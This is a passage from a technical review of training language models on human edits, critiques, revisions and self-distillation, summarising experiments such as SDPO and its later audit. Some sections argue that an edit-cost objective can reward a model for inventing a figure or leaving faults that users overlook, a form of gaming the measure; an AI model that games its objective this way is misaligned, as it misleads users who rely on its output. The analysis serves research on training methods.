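Fine-tuning on the edited summaries made the models' drafts more like the clinicians' on several measures, but also increased unsupported content. Jeong and colleagues then split each edit into separate changes and reversed those that the input didn't support or that reflected one clinician's personal style. Training on the filtered summaries kept much of the improvement and avoided most of the extra unsupported content.

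The high rate of unsupported edits was estimated from real notes, but the evidence that such edits teach models to guess comes from simulated edits. Real edits probably have the same effect, because the training target contains the same kind of unsupported statement. DPO may not avoid the problem, since the version with the extra fact is still the preferred one in the pair.

Removing personal edits also has a drawback when a model serves only one person. One doctor's fondness for bullet points is noise for a model that serves a whole hospital, but it is useful information for that doctor's own assistant, and it is the kind of preference that Gao and colleagues set out to learn.

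### Edit cost as an objective

Training a model to minimise edits can reward guessing even more directly. If the model leaves out "at a cost of 2 million euros", the reader has to insert seven tokens. If it guesses "3 million", the reader has to change only one, or none if they don't notice the mistake. Training can therefore teach the model to invent a figure instead of leaving it out.

The measure also doesn't account for how much a change matters. Correcting the date of the vote changes one token, while turning a paragraph into bullet points may change dozens. Dividing by the length of the response also encourages padding. The penalty for an eight-token edit is 0.62 in a 13-token summary, but only 0.20 if the model has added 27 harmless tokens that the reader leaves unchanged.

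Above all, edit cost can't distinguish a good response from one that the user didn't bother to change. Misra and colleagues define the ideal policy by its edit cost, so in their theory a fault that users never fix doesn't count against a policy. A model could fully meet their guarantees and still make every mistake that its users overlook. Studies of real editors are needed to measure how often people leave faults in place.

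These objections follow from the definition of edit cost, and the experiments don't measure how large the effects are. Misra and colleagues used edit cost as their only measure of success. Gao and colleagues also asked seven people to compare 15 pairs of summaries, and a majority preferred the summary from Gao's method in 11 pairs. The other summary in each pair came from a model that had the raw edits in its prompt, so the comparison doesn't show whether summaries that need less editing are also more accurate.

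## Experiments on training with critiques and the revisions they prompt

Developers can use a critique to change a model's weights in several ways. The oldest is to have a model revise its answer after reading the critique, then fine-tune on the revision. Newer methods train a model to give the kind of answer that critics praise, or to predict the critique.

### Fine-tuning on the best revision

For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues wrote critiques of 100 summaries of Reddit posts, and a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions wrote 20 revisions of each summary. A program kept the revision closest in meaning to the critique, because critiques often describe what a better summary would include. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions.

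Human evaluators preferred the new model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the critiques may have contributed little.

A larger experiment got less impressive results from so few critiques. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to work on 5,000 posts. For each post, one annotator described the most important fault in a summary, wrote an ideal summary, and chose the better of two other summaries. This let the researchers compare critiques, corrected responses and preferences on the same posts.

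Evaluators compared each model's summaries with the annotators' own, which were better than the Reddit users'. They preferred the model's summary 31.3% of the time after fine-tuning on 5,000 revisions, 28.9% after fine-tuning on the annotators' ideal summaries, and 27.3% after fine-tuning on unrevised summaries. The difference between the first two rates is only about one standard error. With 100 critiques, fine-tuning on revisions worked no better than fine-tuning on unrevised summaries.

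The preferences worked better than the critiques. A reward model trained on them picked the best of 64 summaries, and evaluators preferred its choices to the output of any fine-tuned model, whether the training set had 100, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. This method requires generating 64 summaries for every request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a critique teaches more than a preference because it contains more bits. Using both raised the rate to 50.8%, which suggests that the two kinds of feedback taught the model different things.

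The 2023 experiment also measured how much the critique added to each revision. Evaluators preferred the revised summary over the original 59.4% of the time when the model was only told to improve it. Adding the critique raised this to 63.9%, and picking the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%. The instruction alone therefore accounted for about half of the total improvement over 50%.

One reason is that the model often failed to act on the critiques. Even the best of five revisions fixed the main fault identified in the critique only 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for revisions without a critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) argues for judging a critique by whether the particular model that reads it uses it to improve, not by how plausible it looks on its own.

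In 2022, only the largest GPT-3 models, with 175 billion parameters, could follow critiques. In a test where models had to remove specific words from a sentence, they succeeded in over a third of cases, while smaller models succeeded in under 9%. Much smaller models can now revise well enough for researchers to base training methods on them.

### Asking for an answer that earns praise

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model on critiques without revisions. A critic comments on the model's answers, and the model learns to produce each answer when given the comment followed by the prompt. After training, the user puts a favourable comment, such as "accurate and clear", before the prompt, and the model writes an answer to match. The paper calls the trained model a *feedback-conditional policy*.

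If $q(c\mid x,y)$ is the probability that the critic writes comment $c$ about answer $y$, ideal training gives

$$\pi(y\mid x,c)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,q(c\mid x,y).$$

Suppose a model writes a good bridge summary 10% of the time, and the critic praises 90% of good summaries and 10% of bad ones. Half of the praised summaries are then good, so a model asked for a praised summary writes a good one half of the time. In a second stage, the model writes answers conditioned on favourable comments, receives new comments on those answers, and is trained again. In the example, this raises the share of good summaries to 90%.

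The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on maths problems, with GPT-5 nano as the critic. After the first stage, the model solved 68.5% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. The untrained model solved 63.8%. So the model had learned what the comments meant, and examples of bad answers had not made its good answers worse.

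After the second stage, the model trained on written critiques averaged 38.7% on five maths benchmarks, about the same as the 38.4% for GRPO on numerical scores from the same critic. Both methods peaked within about 30 steps of this stage, so the model learned no faster from written critiques.

Both methods used the same critic, which makes the comparison fair in one important way. But the researchers instructed the critic not to say where an answer went wrong or how to improve it. It could call an answer correct but long-winded, for example, though it couldn't point out a sign error in the third step. The experiment therefore compares scores with brief, general comments and doesn't test detailed critiques. The researchers also used scores in the comment-based method, to decide which comments counted as praise.

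In the second stage, the critic's comments about length made the model's answers shorter and shorter. When prompts asked for concise answers, the model wrote shorter ones, the critic praised them as concise, and training on that praise shortened later answers further. Removing comments about length stopped this.

### Why learning to revise may not improve first answers

Song and colleagues wanted the model to benefit from detailed critiques during training, even though it would not receive any when deployed. The obvious approach is multi-turn reinforcement learning, in which the model answers, reads a critique, revises its answer, and receives a reward for each answer.

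The problem is that rewarding a good revision mainly makes the model more likely to write it *after that critique*. Training raises $\pi(y_1\mid x_1)$, where $y_1$ is the revision and $x_1$ contains the prompt, the first answer and the critique. It does not directly raise $\pi(y_1\mid x_0)$, the probability of the same answer to the original prompt $x_0$.

First answers also receive their own updates, but these depend on the total reward from both turns. If every first answer to a prompt is wrong and half lead to correct revisions, training favours the wrong answers that were easiest to fix.

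On logic puzzles, a model trained this way was right 64% of the time after a critique but only 35% on its first attempt. Ordinary GRPO without critiques reached 37%.

### Imitating the revisions

The first remedy from Song and colleagues treats the revision as if the model had written it straight away. The model writes $N$ answers to a prompt, reads a critique of each, and revises each one. Training then changes $\log\pi(y_1^i\mid x_0)$ for each revision in proportion to its advantage:

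$$A_i=r(x_0,y_1^i)-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}r(x_0,y_0^j).$$

The number subtracted from the reward, called the *baseline*, is the average score of the first answers. The average score of the revisions would be a poor baseline because the updates would vanish whenever every revision was correct. With the first answers as the baseline, the updates shrink only as the model learns to answer correctly without critiques. A correct revision has an advantage of 0.875 when one of eight first answers is correct, and 0.125 when seven are.

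One could instead subtract the score of the answer that the model revised. That makes the updates noisier, because they depend on one first answer instead of an average over eight. It also gives no credit for a good revision when the first answer was already correct.

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) puts first drafts and revisions in one group and compares each one's score with the group average. If one of eight drafts and seven of eight revisions are correct, the average is 0.5, so a correct revision still scores well above it. The method also rewards good revisions separately, to make the model better at using feedback.

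In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model revises by combining the strengths of several of its answers to the same prompt into one new answer. It sees each earlier answer with a score and a critique. For example, if one bridge summary has the right date and another mentions the ferry, the new summary could include both.

### Trading variance for bias

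The revisions come from a model that has read a critique. To correct for this exactly, training would multiply each update by the importance weight introduced earlier,

$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x_0)}{\pi(y_1\mid x_1)}.$$

With these weights, the average update points in the direction that most improves first answers. Subtracting the average score of the first answers as a baseline doesn't change the average update, because the baseline is fixed before the model writes its revision and the weighted gradient it multiplies averages to zero.

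In practice, the weights vary far too much to be useful. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, Song and colleagues found that the log-probabilities with and without the critique differed by only 0.13 per token on average. Over whole solutions, these differences added up to about 142, which corresponds to a factor of more than $10^{61}$. Limiting the weights to a narrow range reduces the variance, but training was still unstable in their experiments, and dropping the weights altogether worked best.

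The drawback is bias, because the average update no longer points exactly towards better first answers. If every revision is correct, the update equals the SFT update on the revisions multiplied by the share of first answers that were wrong. The model may therefore learn to imitate revisions that it could only have written after seeing the critique. Clinicians' edits carry the same risk when they add facts missing from the model's input.

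Using first answers as the baseline worked better than using revisions. Imitating the correct revisions with no baseline, the variant closest to Scheurer's method, did worse than both.

### Predicting the critique

The second remedy trains the model to write the critique itself. Alongside multi-turn reinforcement learning, it minimises

$$-\log\pi(c\mid x,y),$$

where $c$ is the critic's comment on answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model never practises giving the revised answer to the original prompt, so it isn't obvious why its first answers should improve.

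Earlier work had suggested that they might. In *critique fine-tuning*, a model learns only to write critiques of given answers. According to *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), this can also make the model better at answering questions. But the quality of the critiques seems to matter. In the feedback-conditional policy experiments, critique fine-tuning on vague comments lowered average maths accuracy from 27.0% to 9.1%. Song's method keeps training the model on answering, which may prevent such a fall.

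Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why predicting critiques could help, which begins with a limit on learning from scores. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Let $g$ be the change in one of the model's weights that would make a sampled answer more likely. Reinforcement learning estimates the best change from the average of $Z=rg$, which is zero for every failed answer. The strength of this signal relative to its size in a typical sample is

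$$\frac{|\mathbb E[Z]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[Z^2]}}
=\sqrt p\;\frac{|\mathbb E[g\mid r=1]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[g^2\mid r=1]}}\ \le\ \sqrt p.$$

The number of samples needed to find even the sign of the average grows as one over the square of this ratio, so it is at least of order $1/p$. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, about 1,000 answers are needed to determine reliably whether to raise or lower a given weight. This is similar to the number of tries the model needs to find one success, which is 1,000 on average by the earlier argument about coverage.

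Critiques avoid this limit because every failed answer comes with text to predict. The proof about predicting critiques assumes that they carry a signal about features of the model that successful answers rarely affect. It shows that training then changes those features, but not that the change improves answers. The proof would also hold for false critiques that affected the same features.

### Results on puzzles, maths and stories

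Song and colleagues tested both methods with Llama 3.1 8B as the learner and Qwen3 235B as the critic. The critic received the problem and the learner's answer, but no reference solution. It analysed the answer step by step, then wrote a critique of at most 200 words that ended with a verdict.

The three kinds of puzzle were Knights and Knaves (working out which of five people always lie), Binary Matrix (finding each cell's distance to the nearest zero), and Shortest Path (finding a route through a small grid). The table shows the quality of first answers, without any critique. Puzzle and maths scores are percentages, and writing scores run from 1 to 10. The MATH500 rows differ in the problems used for training.

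| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Multi-turn GRPO | Imitating revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, DAPO problems | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, DeepMath problems | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
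| LitBench stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on two of the puzzles, where the test problems closely resemble the training ones. In maths they are much smaller, at 2 to 8 percentage points over GRPO. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 5.8% with GRPO to 8.8% at best, a gain of less than one problem out of 30.

In creative writing, training models to imitate revisions worked better than training them to predict critiques. Language models judged the writing, so the scores may not reflect human readers' preferences. The improvement was smaller on WritingBench, which includes business, legal and academic writing, than on the stories used for training.

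Ordinary multi-turn GRPO raised first-answer accuracy to 95% on Binary Matrix, which is an exception to the argument about multi-turn training. Learning to revise can therefore sometimes improve first answers without any special method.

Critiques clearly made success more common from the start in maths, but not on every task, which complicates the idea that this is how they help. The untrained model solved 37.6% of MATH500 on its first try and 58.3% by its second, though some of this gain may come simply from having another try. On Binary Matrix and Shortest Path, critiques gave the untrained model no measurable help, and it had to learn how to use them during training before its revisions became worth imitating.

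A model that can predict critiques can also criticise its own answers at inference time. In tests with up to five rounds of self-criticism, accuracy improved over the first few rounds and then levelled off.

### Replacing the critique with a verdict

A model given a critique is told that its answer was wrong and gets another try, and either of these might help without any detail about the error. To test this, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, and otherwise trained the model in the same way, on Knights and Knaves puzzles and on maths.

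Imitating revisions was clearly less effective with these verdicts than with full critiques. This is good evidence that the content of the critiques mattered, because both models had a second try and were told whether the first had failed. With multi-turn GRPO, critiques and verdicts led to similar first answers on Knights and Knaves, as expected if that method doesn't transfer a critique's benefit to the first answer.

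The multi-turn GRPO control is more informative than the table's comparison with single-turn GRPO. Single-turn GRPO had no critiques or revisions and used a different training objective from the new methods, so any of these differences could explain its lower scores. Multi-turn GRPO had critiques from the same critic, so its lower scores show that how a model trains on critiques matters a great deal.

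### A critic that knows more than the learner

The control doesn't show where the useful content came from. The critic was a newer model with almost 30 times as many parameters as the learner. If the critic could solve the problem, its critique could pass on part of the solution, and training on the revisions would then resemble copying a stronger model's answers.

The critiques in some of the paper's examples differ in how much they reveal. In a Shortest Path puzzle, the model claimed that no route existed. The critic listed the cells on a route from start to finish, and the revision followed it. In a maths problem with an arithmetic slip, the critique gave the correct total, 56,841. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, the critique pointed out faulty reasoning and gave advice on method without saying who was lying, and the revision still reached the right answer.

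Further experiments could separate the effect of criticism from the effect of a stronger teacher. One could train the learner directly on the critic's own solutions. If that worked just as well, the critiques would mainly be a way of passing on the larger model's knowledge. Another could have the learner's own model write the critiques. Similar gains with a critic of the same size would show that the feedback itself was responsible. Song and colleagues didn't run either comparison or vary the size of the critic.

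Relying on a stronger model as the critic may not matter to a developer who has one and wants to improve a small model. It matters more to developers of the most capable models, who have no stronger critic to use. Song and colleagues give this as a reason why ordinary distillation can't train frontier models, and the same objection applies to their experiment. Human experts or programs such as compilers could replace the critic, but the experiment didn't test them.

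The contrast with the feedback-conditional policy fits this explanation. GPT-5 nano was given the correct final answer but told not to discuss specific errors, and its comments led to about the same accuracy as its scores. Song's critic had no such restriction, and its critiques led to large gains on some tasks. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different learners, tasks and training methods. But it agrees with the theoretical result that the value of feedback depends on how much it reveals about the solution, not on whether it is written in words.

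### The cost of critiques

The comparison with GRPO also leaves out the computation needed for the critiques. For every eight answers that GRPO scores, the new methods may also need eight critiques and eight revisions. The critic uses about 22 billion of its parameters for each token it generates, while the learner uses 8 billion. If answers, critiques and revisions are all equally long, generating the text takes nearly five times as much computation as for single-turn GRPO. The figure would be lower when many first answers are correct, because the model doesn't revise those.

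GRPO might not have caught up on the puzzles even with five times the computation. On Shortest Path, it got stuck answering that no route existed for every puzzle. If it was still doing so at the end of training, its 38.5% is the share of puzzles with no route, and more training might have changed nothing. The gains in maths are small enough that equal computation could plausibly remove some of them. A comparison with equal computation would settle this, but the published results don't include one.

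Stanford AI Lab argues that critiques take little extra effort because an evaluator has already done the reasoning needed to give a score and only has to write it down. This argument works well for human reviewers, and for AI research agents whose tasks take 5 to 30 minutes each. It is weaker for maths and puzzles, where a short program can check the final answer with almost no compute, while a critique requires a large model to read the whole solution.

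### Changing the prompt instead of the weights

Lee and colleagues' method, Feedback Descent, only edits text, so it doesn't have to turn critiques into weight updates. Song and colleagues used it to improve their learner's prompt. Accuracy on Knights and Knaves stayed almost unchanged, at 5.5%, but the score for LitBench stories rose from 4.20 to 8.25, well above GRPO's score. A better prompt can include a description of what readers like in a story, but it may not enable a small model to carry out a long deduction.

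The method may be able to do better than it did in this test. Song and colleagues had to write their own version because no public code existed, and they ran it for only five rounds. Stanford AI Lab reports improvements over as many as 1,000 rounds, and better results than GRPO on four tasks that involved improving prompts.

### Words and numbers in robot control

The clearest comparison between critiques and the same critiques reduced to numbers comes from outside language modelling. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to control simulated robots and vehicles, using a few expert demonstrations and a larger set of mixed quality.

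A hand-written program described each action in three parts: how far the task had progressed, whether the action was good, and how to adjust the movement. A small language model then learned to predict these descriptions from the robot's situation and action. The controller was trained on expert demonstrations, with an extra penalty when the language model assigned the description of the expert's action a lower probability given the controller's action than given the expert's.

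This solves the problem that a critique has no gradient. The language model's prediction changes smoothly with the robot's movement, so one can compute which small change in the movement would make the expert's description more likely. This method is harder to use on written answers, because a word can't be changed by a small amount.

Yang and colleagues also trained versions with the descriptions converted to a single number or a set of three categories. The table shows average success rates (%) over eight tasks for a simple controller and a diffusion controller, which produces an action by gradually removing noise.

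| Training signal | Simple controller | Diffusion controller |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 72 | 79 |
| Descriptions reduced to a number | 73 | 78 |
| Descriptions reduced to categories | 74 | 79 |
| Descriptions in words | 79 | 83 |

The number, the categories and the words all came from the same program, so a stronger critic can't explain these differences. The advantage of words over numbers is therefore better evidence for rich feedback than Song's comparison with GRPO. It is less clear why words beat categories, since Yang and colleagues say the categories encode the same information. The benefit may come from how the language model represents the descriptions. Results also varied a lot between training runs on some tasks.

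The advantage depended on accurate descriptions. On a task that involved putting a lid on a box, the simple controller succeeded 80% of the time with descriptions from the hand-written program. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the descriptions, the rate fell to 55%, about the same as with randomly shuffled descriptions or none. Its advice on how to adjust the movement agreed with the program's only 19% of the time. The diffusion controller did better with o4-mini's descriptions, reaching 71%, but only after the researchers used a larger language model to learn them.

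## Experiments on using the critiqued model as its own teacher

Training on revisions requires the model to write a second answer after each critique, often one it would almost never write unaided. In self-distillation, the model instead reads the feedback and recomputes the probability of each token in its original answer. Training then moves the model towards these new probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced one version, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO).

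### Re-scoring an answer after feedback

In one of their examples, a user asks Qwen3 8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's function ends with `return list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the user replies, "Don't include n." SDPO handles this in four steps:

1. The model answers the prompt $x$ with a response $y$. In this role it is the *student*.
2. A person, a test program or another model supplies feedback $f$.
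3. The same model reads $x$ and $f$ and computes the probability of every possible next token at each position in $y$. In this role it is the *self-teacher*, and it writes nothing new.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities, which it computes without the feedback, towards the self-teacher's.

In Python, `range(1, n + 1)` ends at n, while `range(1, n)` ends at n - 1. The self-teacher's predictions differed from the student's at only a few tokens, around the part of the range that had to change, even though the feedback contained no code.

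SDPO minimises the loss

$$L_{\text{SDPO}}=\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before position $t$. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero only if they are identical. Training treats the self-teacher's distribution as fixed, because otherwise the model could also reduce the loss by learning to ignore feedback.

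The gradient of this loss has the form of a reinforcement learning update in which every possible token $v$ at every position has its own advantage:

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the feedback lowers the probability of "+" after "n" from 0.9 to 0.1 and raises that of a closing bracket from 0.08 to 0.85. Their advantages are then about −2.2 and 2.4. The token "return" has an advantage near zero because the feedback hardly changes its probability. GRPO would give every token in the function the same advantage. If every attempt failed, GRPO would provide no training signal, but SDPO could still get one from the feedback.

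Re-scoring is much faster than writing a revision, because the model can process all positions at once. It also avoids the very large importance weights that come with revisions, since the student wrote the text without seeing any feedback. But as Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge, the updates are still biased because they follow the self-teacher's judgement and not the reward.

The self-teacher also has to change slowly. In the coding experiments described below, when the self-teacher always used the student's latest weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Keeping the original weights gave 48.8%, and two ways of updating them gradually gave 49.3% and 50.6%.

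### Error messages, critiques and solutions

Different forms of feedback help the self-teacher in different ways. After the function above fails a test, an error message might show that the expected output for n = 3 was [1, 2] and the actual output was [1, 2, 3]. A critique might be that the range should stop before n. A solution would be a working program, perhaps ending in `return [i for i in range(1, n)]`. After reading this solution, the self-teacher may give "[" a higher probability than "list" after "return", although "list" was also a good choice.

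In the coding experiments, SDPO used error messages and solutions, not critiques. If any of the model's attempts at a problem passed the tests, the self-teacher received that program as a correct solution. It received the error message or failed test only when no attempt had passed. After up to 60 training steps, accuracy was 48.3% with both kinds of feedback, 42.6% with solutions alone, and 39.9% with error messages alone.

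A closely related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), gives the teacher a reference solution from the dataset. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review by Robert and Qader (2026), two teams independently proposed OPSD and SDPO within days of each other, and more than two hundred works have followed. Most audits of self-distillation test teachers that see solutions, so their results may not apply to teachers that see critiques.

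### The original results

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on the 131 programming contest problems in LiveCodeBench v6. Qwen3 8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

Part of SDPO's gain over GRPO came from the feedback itself and part from having a separate advantage for each token. When the researchers averaged the advantages into one number per response, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by less. SFT on successful answers that the self-teacher wrote with access to the feedback reached 42.7%, less than SDPO.

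SDPO's advantage over GRPO was larger for bigger models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. This makes sense if a model has to understand feedback well before it can teach itself.

In tests on science questions and software tool use, the only feedback was the model's own correct answers to the same question. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, and SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's.

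### Coding problems the model had not seen

*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined a serious weakness in the coding result. Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on all 131 problems using half of each problem's test cases, then evaluated it on the same problems with all the test cases. This mainly shows how well the model learned those problems, because a program that passes half of a problem's tests will usually pass the rest, which check the same specification.

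In their October 2026 re-examination, Adhinarta and colleagues trained on half of the problems and set the other half aside. They otherwise followed the original setup, with four training runs for each method and model. The table shows accuracy (%) after 80 steps, about the length of the original experiment.

| Model | Training problems, new tests: SDPO | Training problems, new tests: GRPO | New problems: SDPO | New problems: GRPO |
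|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 44.1 | 41.2 | 30.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 43.0 | 41.8 | 33.9 | 36.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 48.5 | 36.2 | 25.2 | 32.7 |

SDPO outperformed GRPO on the training problems for all three models but did worse on new ones. After 200 steps, GRPO had raised accuracy on new problems by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 percentage points, in the order of the table, while SDPO had lowered it by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points.

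There were only about 65 new problems, so a fall of 2.5 points is fewer than two problems. SDPO's small losses with the Qwen models may therefore be chance. SDPO scored at least five points below GRPO with every model, and that gap is less likely to be chance. The model also wrote fewer distinct programs for each training problem after SDPO than after GRPO, which suggests that it had memorised particular solutions.

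### Longer training and other subjects

With the Qwen models, SDPO improved quickly on the training problems and then slowed, and GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps. By step 200, Qwen3 8B solved 46.2% of the training problems with GRPO and 44.0% with SDPO, judged only on test cases not used in training. With Olmo, SDPO stayed ahead on the training problems.

Adhinarta and colleagues also repeated the science and tool-use experiments with Qwen3 8B. They trained a separate model on each of five subjects and tested it on all five. After 200 steps, SDPO and GRPO did about equally well on the subject used for training, averaging 66.1% and 67.0% respectively. SDPO was clearly better in chemistry, and GRPO in tool use.

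Training on any of the four sciences with SDPO, however, lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6. After SDPO training on chemistry, for example, accuracy in materials science fell from 59.0% to 36.0%. Training on tool use with SDPO, by contrast, slightly improved accuracy on the other subjects.

Hübotter and colleagues had found less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO after training on code. Average scores on general tests of knowledge, writing and following instructions fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. The harm therefore seems to depend on the training task. In the science experiments, the self-teacher received only correct answers to multiple-choice questions, which may lead a model to pick an option without much reasoning.

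### The direction of the updates

A perfect self-teacher would raise the probability of every correct answer by the same factor relative to every wrong one. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that imitating such a teacher changes the model's weights in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. They compared SDPO's first update with the direction that would most improve accuracy on new problems to see how close real self-teachers come to this ideal.

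They measured the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A positive value means that a small enough step improves accuracy on new problems, and a negative value means that it reduces accuracy. For Qwen3 8B, the cosine was −0.17 for SDPO and 0.12 for GRPO. For Olmo, it was 0.06 for SDPO and 0.42 for GRPO. SDPO's value for Qwen3 14B was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

SDPO's updates were almost the same from one run to the next, while GRPO's varied greatly. Self-distillation thus has the low noise its designers wanted, but its updates point in a less useful direction. However, the measurement covers only the start of training, and the researchers estimated the ideal direction with GRPO itself, which may favour GRPO somewhat.

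### What remains of the original result

Models learn their training problems faster with SDPO than with GRPO. The audit reproduced this at 80 steps with all three models, including on test cases held out from training. The evidence no longer supports the broader claim that SDPO makes models better at programming than GRPO does. Hübotter and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

Fast learning on a particular problem can still be valuable. Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO to solve individual coding problems that the model almost never solved by repeated sampling. After each attempt at a problem, they updated the model's weights using the feedback. This matched repeated sampling's chance of finding a solution with a third as many attempts. Training repeatedly on the same problem is appropriate here because the aim is to solve that problem. The audit did not test this use.

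The audit covers two model families and only tasks with checkable answers. Its teachers saw error messages and solutions, so it doesn't show whether teachers that see critiques would have the same problems.

### The limits of copying a better-informed teacher

A student can't fully match a teacher that sees more than it does. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) make this precise in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*. Let $q_f$ be the teacher's distribution over the next token after it has seen $f$. The student doesn't see $f$, so it has to use one distribution $p$ whatever $f$ turns out to be. The best choice is the average over everything the teacher might have seen,

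$$p^*=\mathbb E_f[q_f].$$

One can check this by splitting the average loss of any student into two parts:

$$\mathbb E_f\,\text{KL}(q_f\|p)=\mathbb E_f\,\text{KL}(q_f\|p^*)+\text{KL}(p^*\|p).$$

Training can reduce the last term to zero by making $p$ equal to $p^*$. The other term doesn't depend on the student, so training can't change it. It equals the information that the teacher's next token gives about $f$ beyond what is already in the student's context.

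For example, suppose half of the solutions to our programming problem start with "list" and half with "[", and the teacher gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever it has seen. The student's best choice is 0.5 for each, and a loss of about 0.37 remains. (SDPO's basic loss reverses the order of the two distributions, which makes the best student a geometric average instead, but the student still can't depend on $f$.)

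Averaging does no harm when both options are good, but it is more dangerous when the teacher is given a fact that the student should work out. A teacher given the final answer to a maths problem may favour stating it early, and a student that imitates this learns to state a plausible number when it should still be calculating. Clinicians' edits can teach a model to guess in the same way.

A student can avoid the averaging on its training problems by memorising them. If a problem always comes with the same solution, the prompt identifies the solution the teacher was given, and a large model can learn the pairing. Accuracy would then rise on the training problems but not on new ones. The coding results fit this explanation, but Adhinarta and colleagues did not test it directly.

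Hossain and colleagues measured how much a teacher relies on information the student doesn't have. They cut off attempts at maths problems partway through and had Qwen3 1.7B finish them. For attempts that originally failed, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time when given a reference solution and 37% without one. For attempts that originally succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher's advantage is concentrated in failed attempts, where the student is least able to copy it.

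Their remedy is to train only on attempts that reach a correct answer. This improved average accuracy by 3.2 to 3.8 points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, while the gain from standard OPSD shrank from 3.05 points for the smallest model to 0.14 for the largest. But the method requires several attempts at each problem and gives up much of the original aim of self-distillation, to learn from failures.

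### Traces of a solution the student never saw

Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, found that some student models referred to "the given solution" in their answers, although only the teacher had been given one and the students had received just the question. Giving the teacher full solutions raised the share of 725 maths problems it could solve within eight attempts from 76.4% to 95.9%, but students trained by this teacher scored 56% on the AIME 2025 competition, below the 66% baseline.

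That fall amounts to three of the competition's 30 problems. Robert and Qader warn that changing the random seed alone can shift a model's AIME score by up to 15 points, so the fall is weak evidence of harm. The answers' text is better evidence of leakage, because a student would be unlikely to mention a given solution unless it was imitating a teacher that had one.

Du and colleagues also found that 3% of tokens accounted for over half of the total disagreement between teacher and student. They had the teacher, which was given an outline of the solution's steps, continue writing from a selection of these high-disagreement points. Within 16 tokens, they counted 507 explicit mentions of the outline and 64 signs of a correction, such as "Wait—not necessarily." Large disagreements were therefore more often a sign of the teacher's access to private information than of a mistake it had detected.

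Self-distillation can also make a model reconsider its work less often. A teacher that is given the solution is less likely to hesitate, so imitating it may discourage words such as "wait", which often come just before a model corrects itself. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, measured this with Qwen3 4B. Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write out long reasoning before answering. With thinking off, 31.6% of the model's answers contained "wait" before training. After training, this fell to 18.2% when the teacher also had thinking off, but rose to 47.0% when the teacher had it on.

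Both teachers saw full solutions, so whether a student learns to backtrack or to stop backtracking depends heavily on the teacher's reasoning style. Training a thinking student with a non-thinking teacher was especially damaging, lowering average accuracy across three sizes of Qwen3 from 53.5% to 36.6%.

### Teachers that solve problems but miss errors

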